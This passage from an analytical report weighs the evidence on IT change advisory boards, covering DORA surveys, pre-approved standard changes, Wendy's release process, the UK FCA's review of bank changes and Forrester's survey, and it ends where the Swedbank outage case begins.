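Some of the report's headline ratios have simpler problems. DORA says that elite performers restore service 2,604 times faster than low performers, but the calculation treats a month as 5,040 hours. One page earlier, DORA correctly uses 730 hours for lead time. Using 730 hours for service restoration too would give a ratio of about 449. The mistake doesn't affect the figures of 2.6 and 1.8, but it is a reason to rely on the direction of DORA's results more than on their size.

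Part of the 2.6 figure also follows from the definitions. Lead time runs from commit to production, so three days spent waiting for a board add three days to it. The survey does suggest that teams don't make up the delay elsewhere. The clear-process result has a similar overlap, because a team that expects timely approval probably has short lead times.

An organisation that has to keep its board can still apply the clear-process result by publishing the steps, deadlines and reasons for rejection, without changing who decides. A university with two fixed meetings a week and a well-explained form might score high on both outside approval and process clarity.

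The 2019 wording also complicates the earlier result on high-risk changes. Many ITIL organisations let routine changes through on peer review and send only significant ones to a CAB. In the earlier survey, such an organisation would probably have chosen "only high-risk changes", which had no link with performance. In 2019, it would probably have agreed that an external body approves significant changes, which was linked to low performance.

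### How waiting could cause failures

DORA's explanation for the harm starts with delay. Suppose the retailer's payments team finishes one change every working day and releases it the same afternoon. The company then requires approval at a meeting every second Thursday. A change finished on the Friday after a meeting waits almost two weeks. Each request needs a form and a place on the agenda, so the team puts its ten finished changes into one request and releases them together.

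If checkout breaks after that release, the engineers have ten changes to check instead of one. Whoever wrote the faulty change may have finished it two weeks earlier and moved on to other work. Rolling back the release removes nine good changes along with the bad one, so the team may try to repair the fault in place, which takes longer. Some faults arise only when two changes interact, and ten changes make 45 possible pairs. Daily releases wouldn't prevent these faults, but each would appear on the day the second change went out, so the team would know where to look.

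The outage may then lead managers to add another approval, which lengthens the wait and makes the next batch larger. DORA calls this a vicious cycle and advises organisations to focus on making changes quicker and safer instead.

Some of the predicted rise in failures comes from how failures are counted. If each change has a 2 per cent chance of breaking the service, 2 per cent of releases fail when changes are released one at a time, and about 18 per cent fail when they are released in batches of ten. The code is just as good in both cases, and batching, if anything, slightly reduces the total number of outages because two faults sometimes arrive in the same release. *Accelerate* gives a software release as an example of a change, so a respondent who counts releases would report the higher failure rate for batches. The main disadvantage of large batches is that faults are harder to find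 and undo, which should show up in restore time, and that is where DORA's results disagree.

The mechanism applies to any delay, whoever causes it. A colleague who took a week to read a pull request would enlarge batches, while a board that answered requests online within an hour would have little effect on them. DORA seems to accept this. Its best performers' lead times lengthened from under an hour in 2018 to under a day in 2019, and DORA suggests that heavier code review, as well as heavier approval, may be responsible.

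### No correlation, or more failures?

*Accelerate* reports no correlation between external approval and change failure rate. In 2019, DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. It also said its data supported the idea that more approvals lead to slower and larger releases, which in turn lead to more failures. These two statements are compatible, since a board that doesn't lower the failure rate may well raise it, but they are harder to reconcile with the lack of correlation reported in *Accelerate*.

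The surveys may simply differ. They had different respondents, and the 2019 constructs replaced the older question with its four options.

External approval may also have two opposing effects on failures that cancel out. If delay leads to larger batches and more failures, yet organisations with external approval have no more failures overall, then something about approval must also prevent failures. The obvious explanation is that boards catch some bad changes, or that engineers prepare more carefully when they expect to face a board. In that case, the "no correlation" result that critics cite as proof that boards do nothing would mean that boards prevent some failures but cause about as many through delay. The remedy would be to keep the review but make it faster.

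DORA may also have claimed more than it measured. The published diagram of the 2019 model has an arrow from heavyweight approval to overall delivery performance, but no box for batch size or for failure rate alone. DORA gives no estimate for the individual steps and describes the later ones only as "likely". I would therefore treat the first part of the chain (more approval, slower and less frequent releases) as supported and the last part (more failures) as a reasonable hypothesis.

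One loosely worded sentence in DORA's 2019 report describes heavyweight approvals as "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Taken literally, this means that they were associated with fewer failures, but the sentence cites the 2014 report, which found almost no effect. *Accelerate* similarly describes external approval as negatively correlated with lead time, and clearly means that lead times were longer. The 2019 sentence probably uses "negatively" in the same sense, so it isn't evidence for boards.

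### Troubled organisations and hidden benefits

DORA warns that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. This tendency could also explain DORA's own results. If unstable systems lead organisations to set up boards, then boards will be correlated with poor performance even if the boards do no harm.

This could hide a real benefit. A company where 30 per cent of changes fail might set up a board and see the rate fall to 15 per cent. Another company might never have had a board and always had a failure rate of 15 per cent. A survey taken afterwards would show no correlation between boards and failure rates, although the board halved the failures at the first company. A survey that followed companies over time could show the improvement.

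Other differences between organisations may matter too. DORA controlled for industry and size, and found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse. It attributes this to heavyweight processes and tightly coupled systems, in which one team cannot release its part without the others. Coupling slows delivery by itself and gives managers a good reason to want a board, so it could produce some of the association between boards and slow delivery. However, Forsgren and colleagues found that an application's age and technology did not predict performance, which counts against the idea that boards are merely a sign of old mainframes.

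In the DORA surveys, the same person reports both the approval process and the results, and the answers depend on who that person is. An engineer who resents change advisory board meetings may describe the process as heavier and delivery as worse than a manager would. *Accelerate* itself cites Forrester research in which executives were especially likely to overestimate their organisation's progress.

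Respondents also report on only one application. In the retailer's case, a network engineer whose router job cut off the standby payments database might truthfully call the change a success, because the network did what he intended. If a board had prevented this clash, his answers would not show the benefit. The surveys are therefore weakest at measuring how well boards prevent clashes between teams, which is the best argument for having them.

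### Finding no effect

Even without these biases, a missing correlation would be weak evidence that boards have no effect on failures. In the 2014 survey, change failure rate did not correlate strongly with any specific practice, including version control and automated testing. The same reasoning would imply that automated tests, which DORA strongly recommends, have no effect on failures either. More likely, the survey measured failure rates too crudely to detect what influenced them.

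The survey recorded change failure rates in wide bands. In 2019, the median answers of the elite, high and medium groups, which together made up 87 per cent of respondents, all fell in the lowest band, 0 to 15 per cent. A team that cut its failure rate from 12 per cent to 6 would have halved its failures and still given the same answer. In 2016, medium performers unexpectedly reported a higher failure rate (31 to 45 per cent) than low performers (16 to 30 per cent). Forsgren and colleagues suggest that the medium group was in the middle of rebuilding old systems, but say that their research doesn't settle the question.

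To show that boards make no important difference, DORA would need to estimate their effect with a plausible range that excludes any worthwhile benefit. Neither the 2014 nor the 2019 report gives such a range. The benefit may well be small, since boards at UK financial firms approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, according to the regulator's findings quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. But for a payments system, even a small reduction in failures could be worth a few days' delay.

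None of this should reassure supporters of boards much. They are asking engineers to wait, so they need to show a benefit, and a survey of 9,200 people didn't find one. Both the 2014 and 2019 surveys linked outside approval to slower delivery, as one would expect when engineers have to wait for it. A company that wants to keep a board for the sake of stability should at least have its own figures to support that choice.

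### DORA's replies and its later advice

The foreword to *Accelerate* is by Martin Fowler, the chief scientist of ThoughtWorks, where Humble had worked for a decade. Fowler recommends the book but notes that surveys "capture subjective perceptions" and wonders how well the sample represents the IT world in general. He says he will have more confidence in the results when other teams confirm them by other methods. He also worries about confirmation bias, because the conclusions match much of what he already advocated.

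Forsgren and colleagues answer that a survey is the best way to gather data quickly from thousands of organisations, and that companies won't sacrifice profits to join a control group. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for findings, they base each hypothesis on existing theory and state it before testing it. To offset the weaknesses of snowball sampling, DORA started in 2019 from a varied set of contacts, including those of its sponsors, and it says the resulting sample largely matches industry trends.

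These are good answers to the charge of careless research, and stating hypotheses first does protect against fishing for results. But they don't address the possibility that troubled organisations add boards, because the data will still support a hypothesis stated in advance if the causation runs the other way. Repeating the survey every year doesn't help either, since each repetition has the same bias.

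Commercial interests are a reason for caution here, as they were with Tripwire. Humble co-wrote the book *Continuous Delivery*, Puppet sells automation, and DORA now belongs to Google Cloud, whose 2019 report found that using the cloud well improves performance. Kim is a partial exception because he had earlier argued for strict change control.

Two surveys involving Puppet had similar results. Puppet and DORA's *2017 State of DevOps Report*, with 3,200 respondents, found that high performers automated significantly more of their change approval than other teams. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, which DORA did not produce, linked the most effective change management to automated testing and deployment and to less rigid, less manual approval. The 2020 report provides some support from outside DORA, but it is not the independent confirmation by other methods that Fowler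 asked for, because it was another industry survey and CircleCI also sells automation.

DORA's current guidance on approval is still based on the 2019 report. DORA advises organisations to make the regular process fast and reliable enough to handle emergency changes too, which would remove most of the need for ITIL's separate emergency route. It also suggests measuring how long changes wait for approval and what share of low-, medium- and high-risk changes needs a manual decision.

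The guidance also warns against treating all changes equally, and recommends detecting high-risk changes early so that they get extra scrutiny. This brings DORA closer to the supporters of risk classes than its reputation suggests. It differs from a traditional ITIL organisation mainly in wanting peers and automated rules, rather than the board, to examine the code. One of its examples from 2019 is a rule that blocks any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a set limit, even if a colleague has approved it.

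## The case for approving routine changes in advance

A third group in the dispute over change approval would approve each type of routine change only once. Reviewers examine the procedure thoroughly the first time, and engineers or a pipeline then repeat it without further approval. Reviewers can spend the time saved on new or dangerous changes. ITIL and DORA both support this approach, although they differ over change advisory boards.

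ITIL calls a routine change approved in advance a standard change. According to a summary of ITIL by BMC, which sells service-management software, an approved standard change needs a new risk assessment only if somebody modifies it. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* similarly warns against treating all changes equally, because people who must review everything cannot concentrate on the changes that need attention.

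A board with one hour a week to consider thirty requests, as the University of Ottawa's would have had, can spend two minutes on each. If 24 of them become standard changes, which would meet Microsoft's target of 80 per cent, the board can spend ten minutes on each of the other six, and the 24 can go ahead without waiting for it to meet.

The board loses little by not reviewing the 24, provided they really are routine. A reviewer would ask the same questions about the fiftieth certificate renewal as about the first, and get the same answers. Only the circumstances change from one time to the next. Restarting the retailer's standby database is harmless on most Saturdays, but it would stop payments if the database team had switched off the main copy that night. Advance approval doesn't account for what else is happening that night, so the restart should still go in the change schedule, or the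 procedure should begin with a check that the main copy is running.

This case depends more on reasoning than on survey evidence, since *Accelerate* found no correlation between performance and approving only high-risk changes.

### How a type of change earns advance approval

Virginia Tech's *Operational Change Management Standard* calls these changes "routine". Whoever is responsible for a system approves the procedure, which authorises named people or roles to use it as often as they need. Some moderate-risk procedures can also qualify as routine, but they should go to the CAB first.

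The procedure has to be written down and has to state clearly which details may vary. Stanford's *Change Types* allows variables such as a patch version, a port number or a server's name. In the retailer's certificate renewal, the website's name could vary, but the supplier and the order of the steps were fixed.

The next requirement is a tested rollback. Virginia Tech asks whether the team can test a change in a realistic environment and whether the team can easily reverse it. A procedure that meets neither condition counts as high-risk and cannot become routine. Rollbacks can also stop working over time. Reinstalling the old certificate helps only while that certificate is valid, so the retailer should require renewal at least a week before it expires.

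The team then needs a record of successful runs. Stanford wants a change to go through the normal process at least three to five times without problems, while UT Austin, in its *Change Management FAQ*, asks for success in the three most recent runs. UT Austin counts a change as unsuccessful if it overran its maintenance window or remained incomplete, even if no user noticed.

Each procedure also needs an owner who keeps it current and answers for it when it fails. Otherwise the approved list fills up with procedures that nobody has read since their authors left.

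At both Stanford and UT Austin, the CAB decides which types of change to approve in advance. The board therefore makes fewer decisions, but each matters more because a mistake affects every later change of that type.

Finally, the retailer needs to set conditions for ending the approval. Virginia Tech recommends periodic reassessment and requires a review after an unsuccessful run. That review should find the cause and recommend revisions. The IRS's *Change Management Policy* (2026), which covers the American tax authority's systems, also requires a review of every failed change. The retailer could go further and suspend the approval automatically after a failed run, after a change of certificate supplier, or when a year has passed without a reassessment. Until somebody restored the approval, each renewal would go through as a normal change. This would slow the work but not stop it, so the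 retailer could suspend approvals readily.

### What a run of successes proves

Three successes are weak evidence that a procedure is reliable, because one that fails one time in five still has a 51 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row. UT Austin counts only the latest three runs, so engineers can keep trying after a failure. On average, a procedure with that failure rate would qualify after about five runs.

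To see how much a clean record proves, let p be the chance that any one run fails. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate p were higher than this bound, a run of n changes with no failures would occur less than one time in 20. The bound is about 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small and ln(0.05) is close to −3.

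The universities' thresholds are low by this measure. *Standard Change Candidates* documents a Rezolve.ai tool that searches past changes for types that might qualify. Its example thresholds are higher and include at least 20 runs, with no rollbacks or serious incidents in the past 12 months. A change manager then accepts, rejects or postpones each candidate.

| Runs without a failure | Who asks for this many | Highest failure rate still plausible |
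|---|---|---|
| 3 | UT Austin, and Stanford at the least | 63% |
| 5 | Stanford at the most | 45% |
| 20 | *Standard Change Candidates*, as an example | 14% |
| 100 | | 3% |
| 300 | | 1% |

A team that wants to show a failure rate below 1 per cent therefore needs about 300 runs without a failure. At one run a week, that takes almost six years. If one run fails, the team needs about 475 in total.

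The calculation assumes that runs are independent and alike. If a script renews the certificates on 300 identical servers in one night, a single fault in the script could break all 300, so a night without failures is closer to one success than to 300. Runs from before a change of supplier are weak evidence about the present procedure. The runs may also differ in who does them, as when the engineer who wrote the procedure carries out the first five herself and leaves the sixth to a newcomer.

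This does not make Stanford's rule reckless. The 45 per cent is the highest failure rate that is still plausible after five clean runs, not an estimate of the real rate, and the calculation leaves out what the engineers know about how the procedure works. The acceptable rate also depends on the blast radius, which is how much of a system and how many users a failure would affect. Five clean runs may be plenty for a change that affects one internal server and takes a minute to reverse, but they are far too few for a change to the payments database. A team that cannot collect hundreds of comparable runs for such a change should probably keep reviewing each one.

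A team can also keep gathering evidence after approving a type of change in advance, because Virginia Tech and others require a record of each routine change.

### Puppet's 2020 survey

Puppet and CircleCI asked 2,415 people about approval and automation at their companies, and distinguished two styles of approval. "Orthodox" approval means a committee approves changes, several levels of management must agree, changes happen only in fixed windows, and the person who requests a change cannot carry it out. Under "adaptive" approval, the team making the change approves it, changes are reviewed afterwards to find improvements, and a team can get approval in advance by proving it can make the change safely. Such advance approval closely resembles the standard change.

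The analysis then sorted respondents into four groups and rated how effective change management was in each.

| Approach | Orthodox approval | Adaptive approval | Automation | Highly effective | Low effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering driven | Low | High | High | 32% | 8% |
| Ad hoc | Low | Low | Low | 20% | 13% |
| Governance focused | High | Low | Low | 11% | 31% |
| Operationally mature | High | High | High | 3% | 59% |

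The operationally mature group had the most automation of the four groups and the most approval of both kinds, adaptive and orthodox, yet it scored worst. Perhaps companies gain little from approving changes in advance if they keep all the old approvals as well.

The effectiveness score should be interpreted with care, though, because it combines deployment frequency and change failure rate with the efficiency of the process and respondents' opinions of it. The ad hoc group came second partly because it had little process, and therefore little inefficiency. Opinions also conflicted with the rest of the score, since the operationally mature group had the highest opinion of its own change management.

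The survey's best-known figure is that companies with highly orthodox approval were nine times more likely to report a very inefficient process (83 per cent, compared with 9 per cent of companies with little orthodox approval). This figure measures perceived inefficiency, not failed changes. A process counted as efficient if changes waited less than two weeks, needed only one approval and little documentation, went to a suitably skilled approver, and did not have to be backed out. Only the last criterion concerns failure. The single-approval criterion also overlaps with the definition of orthodox approval, because a company that requires several levels of management to agree is both orthodox and inefficient by definition.

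Company size also complicates the comparison. The engineering-driven companies were mostly small, while 40 per cent of the governance-focused respondents worked for companies with more than 5,000 employees, and efficiency fell as headcount rose. Companies with heavy approval were not slower at everything. Among companies with the most developed DevOps practices, 75 per cent of the operationally mature ones could fix a critical security flaw within a day, compared with 60 per cent of the engineering-driven ones. However, only 8 per cent of the operationally mature companies could deploy on demand, compared with 45 per cent of the engineering-driven ones.

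According to a press release from Puppet (2020), the outside research firm ONR hosted the survey and analysed the data. Puppet and CircleCI, which both sell automation, wrote the report. The survey is reasonable evidence that several layers of approval frustrate the people who work under them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of approving routine changes in advance.

### How Wendy's cut back its board

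Stanke and Elemary (2023), in *DevOps and CAB*, describe how Wendy's, an American hamburger chain, reduced its board's role in changes to its digital ordering systems. Elemary, a consultant, was the principal architect of those systems, and Stanke worked for Google Cloud, Wendy's partner in the project.

When Elemary's team arrived in October 2022, Wendy's released new code about every six weeks. Earlier testing and closer cooperation between teams cut this to two weeks within three months, and then progress stopped. The CAB met on Tuesdays and Thursdays and wanted the paperwork 24 hours beforehand. Elemary found that a feature built in a week took roughly another week to release, and that a change ready in a day or two still took at least three days to reach customers.

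Wendy's then loosened approval in four steps:

1. A smaller "digital CAB" of engineers and managers who knew the systems answered requests in a chat channel as they arrived. Each change needed two approvals.
2. Teams could deploy standard changes without telling anyone. Most of the work fell into this class, and the digital CAB looked only at changes that affected the architecture.
3. Even those changes could go ahead if nobody objected in the channel within 30 to 60 minutes.
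4. Teams deployed first and told the channel afterwards.

The second step matches ITIL's standard change. By the fourth step, teams were making even the architectural decisions themselves, which is closer to DORA's position than to the middle view.

Wendy's deployed more than once a day on average in September 2023, a record for the company. It had 14 serious incidents in 2021, 13 in 2022 and two in 2023 by the time of the talk that autumn. At the 2022 rate it would have had about ten by the end of September, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

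The new approvals may not be the explanation either. The totals for 2021 and 2022 cover the two highest levels of severity, but Elemary described the two incidents in 2023 as the highest level, so the counts may not be comparable. Wendy's was also reorganising its teams and testing. The auditor had certified the old process in specific terms that took two and a half months to revise, so the old board probably still governed releases for the first few months of 2023. Stanke and Elemary also had a professional interest in the project's success. Still, their account shows that a large company can release far more often, with most changes skipping individual approval, without reporting an increase in serious incidents.

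### Mislabelled changes and drifting procedures

People may be tempted to stretch an exemption from review. An engineer with a Friday deadline can call a new database change "standard" because it resembles an approved one, and managers under pressure may do the same with whole categories of change. In the opinion piece *The governance black hole*, xentrixus complains that organisations reclassify moderate-risk changes as standard after limited success and group complex work under broad headings. This is one writer's impression, but it is plausible where a change can qualify as standard after three to five runs.

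In Puppet and CircleCI's survey, respondents at operationally mature companies said that teams regularly bypassed change management without consequences and that approvers rubber-stamped many changes. Governance-focused companies relied on orthodox approval too, but tended to follow the process. This is indirect evidence that heavy approval may encourage evasion, although it doesn't make evasion inevitable.

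The most direct remedy is to stop engineers from choosing the label themselves. If a standard change can start only from an approved template, and the template leaves open only the server's name and the patch version, an engineer cannot use it to make a different change. A pipeline can enforce this by running only the approved script. Where people still choose the label, somebody has to check it. UNC's *Standard on IT Change Management* assigns the auditing of standard changes to the CAB, which suits a board that no longer spends its meetings approving them.

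Auditors can use the same 3/n rule to decide how many records to read. If they draw 60 at random from the changes labelled standard and find every label correct, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of all such labels are wrong. The rule's assumptions hold better here than for runs of a procedure, because the random draw prevents anyone from choosing the easy cases.

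A correctly labelled change can still become riskier over time. For example, somebody adds a restart to the certificate procedure to clear a fault, and a year later somebody else adds an update to the server's security settings. Both edits seem sensible, but together they mean that a renewal could lock out customers with older browsers. The approval should therefore apply to one exact version of the procedure. ServiceNow's *Modify or retire a standard change template* (2025) describes a tool that submits template edits for approval, and teams that keep their scripts with the rest of their code can require review of every edit.

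Version control won't help when the procedure stays the same but the systems around it change. A restart that was harmless when one program used the server may be dangerous once six do. Virginia Tech cites changes in its systems as a particular reason for periodic reassessment, which an expiry date on each approval would ensure.

If a procedure must requalify after every correction, with three or five new runs as a normal change, engineers will put up with a clumsy step instead of fixing it. The owner could approve edits that only clarify the instructions, while any edit that alters what happens on the live system would need a new assessment and a new set of clean runs.

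## Do boards reduce failed changes? Evidence from banks and industry surveys

The DORA and Puppet surveys relied on people's memories of their failed changes. Company records are better evidence, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, collected a large set of them. The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* covers over a million changes that firms made to live systems in 2019. It was published on 5 February 2021, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *Implementing Technology Change Successes and Pitfalls in Financial Services* (2021). Its best-known finding is that change advisory boards (CABs) approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed. A useless board and a very good one could both have that approval rate, so it doesn't support the critics who cite it as a sign that boards don't work.

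### The UK regulator's review

In 2018 and 2019 most firms told the FCA that their change management was mature, yet changes were still among the main causes of the failures they reported. Firms reported nearly 1,000 material incidents in 2019 and attributed 17 per cent of them to changes.

The FCA asked 23 firms (eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurance) for 18 measures, including how many changes of each type they had made, how many incidents followed and how many of those affected customers. The firms also answered a questionnaire about their controls, testing and release methods. Four more firms supplied a full year of change and incident tickets, and company directors answered a confidential survey about their confidence in approving and delivering changes. In workshops, firms discussed possible explanations for the results.

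The FCA gave each firm a score that combined incidents per change with the incidents' severity, duration and whether customers noticed them. It then used cluster analysis to group firms with similar scores and looked for practices that the best performers shared. This is a sensible way to explore the data, but dividing 23 firms into groups leaves only a few in each. The review's text also gives the direction of each correlation but not its strength.

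| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Incidents per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6 |
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8 (2,600 incidents) |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5 |

The change failure rate here is the share of changes that caused an incident. An incident is an unplanned interruption to a service, a drop in its quality, or a component failure that had not yet affected a service. The 8.5 per cent that Andrade and colleagues reported in Brazil isn't comparable, because it also counts changes that only missed their time window. Banks with failure rates of 1.6 and 3.8 per cent would be indistinguishable in DORA's survey, because both rates fall in its lowest band.

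The review gives two totals for incidents that resulted from changes, 13,767 in the main text and "nearly 20,000" in an annex. Divided by a million changes, they give rates of about 1.4 and 2 per cent, one below and one above the published 1.6. The FCA doesn't explain the difference. The larger total may include the four firms that supplied full logs, but that is a guess. With either total, major changes caused incidents at two to three times the rate of all other changes.

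Although the failure rate was low, failed changes caused an average of 80 customer-facing incidents per firm in the year. Changes caused 7.4 per cent of all customer-facing incidents, but 24 per cent of those that firms rated high severity.

The FCA had tested its method in a pilot on data from 2018. It asked five firms for complete logs and dropped one because its data were too poor. The remaining four had made over 100,000 changes, 98.9 per cent of which succeeded. The FCA also concluded from the pilot that firms could use their CABs more effectively to reduce risk.

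### Why major changes fail more often

Major changes usually needed a board's approval, and they failed more than twice as often as the average change. This is weak evidence against boards, because the FCA defines a major change as one that a firm considers high in risk or impact. Firms therefore picked out these changes because they expected more trouble from them.

Suppose 8 per cent of a bank's major changes would fail without a board, and its board prevents half of those failures. The remaining 4 per cent would still be far above the average failure rate for all changes. At another bank, 4 per cent of major changes might fail with or without a board. The two banks' records would show the same failure rate, even though only the first bank's board prevents failures.

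Emergency changes receive the least scrutiny beforehand, yet only 1.5 per cent of them caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other types. This is weak evidence for abolishing review, because the low rate may have other explanations. The FCA suggests that an incident is often already open when engineers make an emergency change, so any further trouble may not count as a new one. It also suggests that engineers may be especially aware of risk during an emergency. A third possible explanation is that many emergency changes restore a version that worked the day before.

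Workshop participants said major changes failed because they were complex and hard to split into smaller pieces. Changes required by new regulations are a common example. A bank may have to alter many systems by a fixed date, which the change advisory board cannot move, though it can ask for a better plan.

Firms also apply the classes differently. Emergency changes made up 3 to 5 per cent of all changes, but some firms classed almost 20 per cent of theirs as emergencies. If firms varied as much in what they called "major", one firm's major changes may have been as safe as another's routine ones.

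A fair comparison needs changes of similar risk. A firm that scores changes using a risk form could compare those just above the threshold for board review with those just below it, because the two groups would be almost equally risky but only one would have gone to the board. This works only if engineers don't understate risks to stay below the threshold. An unusual number of scores just below it would suggest that they do. The FCA review makes no comparison of this kind.

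### What a 90 per cent approval rate can show

Boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and some firms' boards rejected none in 2019. The FCA says this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism". However, whether a board prevents failures depends on which changes it rejects, which the approval rate doesn't show.

If all 68,000 major changes in the published figures passed a board that approved exactly 90 per cent of requests, the boards received about 75,556 requests (68,000 ÷ 0.9) and rejected about 7,556. If each failed change caused one incident, the 2,600 incidents came from 2,600 approved changes.

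Let q be the share of rejected changes that would have failed if they had gone ahead. The boards prevented 7,556 × q failures, and the share of all potential failures that they prevented is:

7,556q ÷ (7,556q + 2,600)

If every rejected change would have failed, q is 1 and the boards prevented about 74 per cent of failures. If the rejected changes were as likely to fail as the approved ones, q is 3.8 per cent and the boards prevented about 290 failures, but only by stopping a tenth of the changes. In that case, the failure rate among the changes that went ahead was the same as it would have been without the boards.

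| Share of rejected changes that would have failed | Failures prevented | Share of potential failures prevented | Failure rate with no board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% (same as approved changes) | 289 | 10% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 756 | 23% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 1,889 | 42% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 3,778 | 59% | 8.4% |
| 100% | 7,556 | 74% | 13.4% |

The top and bottom rows are both unrealistic. A board would need perfect foresight to reject only changes that would fail, and it would be surprising if a board's rejections were no better than chance. The middle rows still range from a modest benefit to a large one, although all five rows have the same approval rate.

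A higher approval rate lowers the maximum share of failures that a board's rejections could have prevented. A board that approved 99 per cent would have rejected about 690 of these changes, preventing at most 21 per cent of failures, and a board that rejected nothing would have prevented none this way. The FCA's finding is therefore much stronger evidence against boards that approved everything than against those that approved close to 90 per cent, but we can't tell from "over 90 per cent" how many boards were at either end.

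The calculation also treats a rejected change as one that never happened, but engineers usually fix the plan or the form and resubmit the change. If the second version works, the board has prevented a failure without losing the change, whereas a rejection over a missing field only causes a delay.

A board can affect changes without rejecting them. It may approve the retailer's database upgrade on condition that the team moves it to Sunday, and the change still counts as approved. Engineers may also prepare more carefully, or drop a bad idea, because they expect to face the board. The FCA suggests that many boards perform a "flight control" role, which would mean they mainly decide when changes can go ahead safely. DORA recommends a similar role, and a board that performs it well may reject almost nothing.

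A bank could measure the board's effect directly with a trial. After engineers submitted their requests, the bank would send a random half of its major changes to the board and the other half to a qualified engineer from another team. Random assignment would make the two halves about equally risky. If the true failure rates were 3.8 per cent without the board and 1.9 per cent with it, about 1,200 changes in each half would give the bank an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The firms in the review averaged almost 3,000 major changes a year, so one firm could finish in about a year. If the board prevented only a quarter of failures, each half would need about 5,600 changes, which would take one firm almost four years.

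Such a trial would measure only the effect of the review itself, because all the engineers would have prepared knowing they might face the board. To also measure the board's effect on preparation, the bank would have to tell them at the start which reviewer they would get. A bank might reasonably refuse to let its most dangerous changes skip the board, but it could start with kinds of change that its board has always approved.

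### What went with success at the UK firms

Supporters of formal control can point to the FCA's finding that a smaller proportion of changes caused incidents at firms whose arrangements for governing technology change had been in place for more than a year. The FCA concludes that robust governance can help to reduce the number and impact of incidents.

"Governance" covers much more than a CAB, though, including oversight by directors and risk management. Most of the firms had introduced their current arrangements only six months to a year earlier. Some may have done so because of a bad outage, and these already troubled firms may make older governance look more effective in the FCA's data than it is. DORA's surveys may be biased against boards in a similar way if troubled companies add them in response to failures.

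The finding on release frequency supports the critics. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates than firms with long release cycles, as DORA's account of batch size would predict. Most firms changed their core systems between once a month and once a quarter. Among firms that changed them at least weekly, 78 per cent had mostly or fully automated their deployments, and 89 per cent used microservices, small programs that teams can release independently.

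Those firms also tended to have little legacy technology (outdated systems still in use). Over 90 per cent of the firms relied on some legacy technology, and firms with more of it had more failed changes. It is therefore hard to tell whether frequent releases made changes safer or whether newer systems allowed both frequent releases and safer changes. *Accelerate* found that a system's age did not matter, but the FCA's result makes it more plausible that boards are merely a sign of old systems, at least in financial firms.

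The FCA's scoring method may also explain part of the link with frequency. The score depends partly on incidents per change, so a firm that splits its work into more changes can lower its rate without having fewer incidents. Puppet and CircleCI make a related point about companies that deploy very often. A company that makes 500 changes a week, of which 1 per cent fail, has five incidents a week, while a company that makes 50 changes, of which 4 per cent fail, has two. The first company's customers may not feel better off despite its lower failure rate, because it has more incidents.

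Unlike firms that released frequently, firms that described more of their development as DevOps had a slightly higher change failure rate, although the FCA says the sample was too small to be conclusive. Some 84 per cent of firms used DevOps in some form, but only 13 per cent used it for all their software delivery, and workshop participants said firms often applied it inconsistently. A firm that releases faster without automating its tests might call that DevOps and see more failures.

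The review gives little support to replacing board approval with a colleague's review and changing nothing else. The FCA criticises firms' heavy reliance on manual testing and peer review because both are "prone to human error". It prefers automated, repeatable steps, although firms told it that automated tests don't remove the need for human oversight. Firms with fewer incidents from failed changes drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to understand what a change might affect. A board can bring together people with that knowledge, and so can a well-chosen list of reviewers.

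Firms in all sectors agreed that dependence on other projects was the most consistent sign of a risky project, which supports the argument for having somebody, such as a board, watch for conflicts between changes. But outside suppliers did over 30 per cent of the sample's development work, and most firms did not effectively track suppliers' changes. This limits a board's ability to coordinate, because it can't reschedule conflicting changes that it doesn't know about.

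### Forrester's survey

To study the question, Forrester surveyed 268 randomly selected people whose daily work included keeping digital systems running, according to its report *The DevOps Hypothesis Is Sound* (2020). Developers qualified only if they had such duties. This sample may suit the question better than DORA's, since people who run a service have to deal with failures, but it is much smaller.

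Effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability (services working when people needed them), and this correlation was among the strongest in the study. But sending every change to a CAB had no correlation with availability, business results or change failure rate. Forrester concludes that companies still need a change process and should question whether they need a board.

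The first result is weaker than it sounds if respondents rated the effectiveness of their own change management. People whose systems rarely fail are likely to think well of their change process. Puppet and CircleCI found that such opinions can mislead, since the companies with the highest opinion of their change management had some of the poorest results.

The second result is about an extreme policy, sending every change to the board. It compares companies that do this with a mixed group, some of which send only dangerous changes and some of which have no board at all. The result is a good reason to stop sending certificate renewals to a committee, but it isn't evidence about a board that sees only major changes, like those in the UK review.

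A survey of 268 respondents has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.17 (0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one). It could easily miss a weaker correlation, and many useful practices probably have only a weak link with failure rates. Forrester tested about 700 correlations and found that about 210, or 30 per cent, held. If none were real, chance alone would produce about 35 at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, so most of the 210 are probably genuine, but a few may not be.

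In other answers, companies in the middle of an agile transformation (a move to short work cycles with frequent releases) were more likely to consider their change process effective at identifying risk, and much more likely to consider it essential for coordination. Companies that had streamlined the process were much more likely to report superior business performance, though successful companies may have more money to spend on streamlining.

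A later Forrester opinion piece, *The 3 Myths Of IT Change Management Are Holding You Back*, calls the CAB an excellent way to examine complex changes and recommends automation for standard ones. It also argues that sending every change to the board could increase risk, because delays and complicated procedures create their own risks. It offers no data for this, and the survey found no correlation with failures, positive or negative.

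### Swedbank's outage in April 2022

Both regulators and critics have used an outage at Swedbank, the Swedish banking group with the most customers, to discuss change control. *Remark and administrative fine* (2023), the decision by Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, describes the case in detail.

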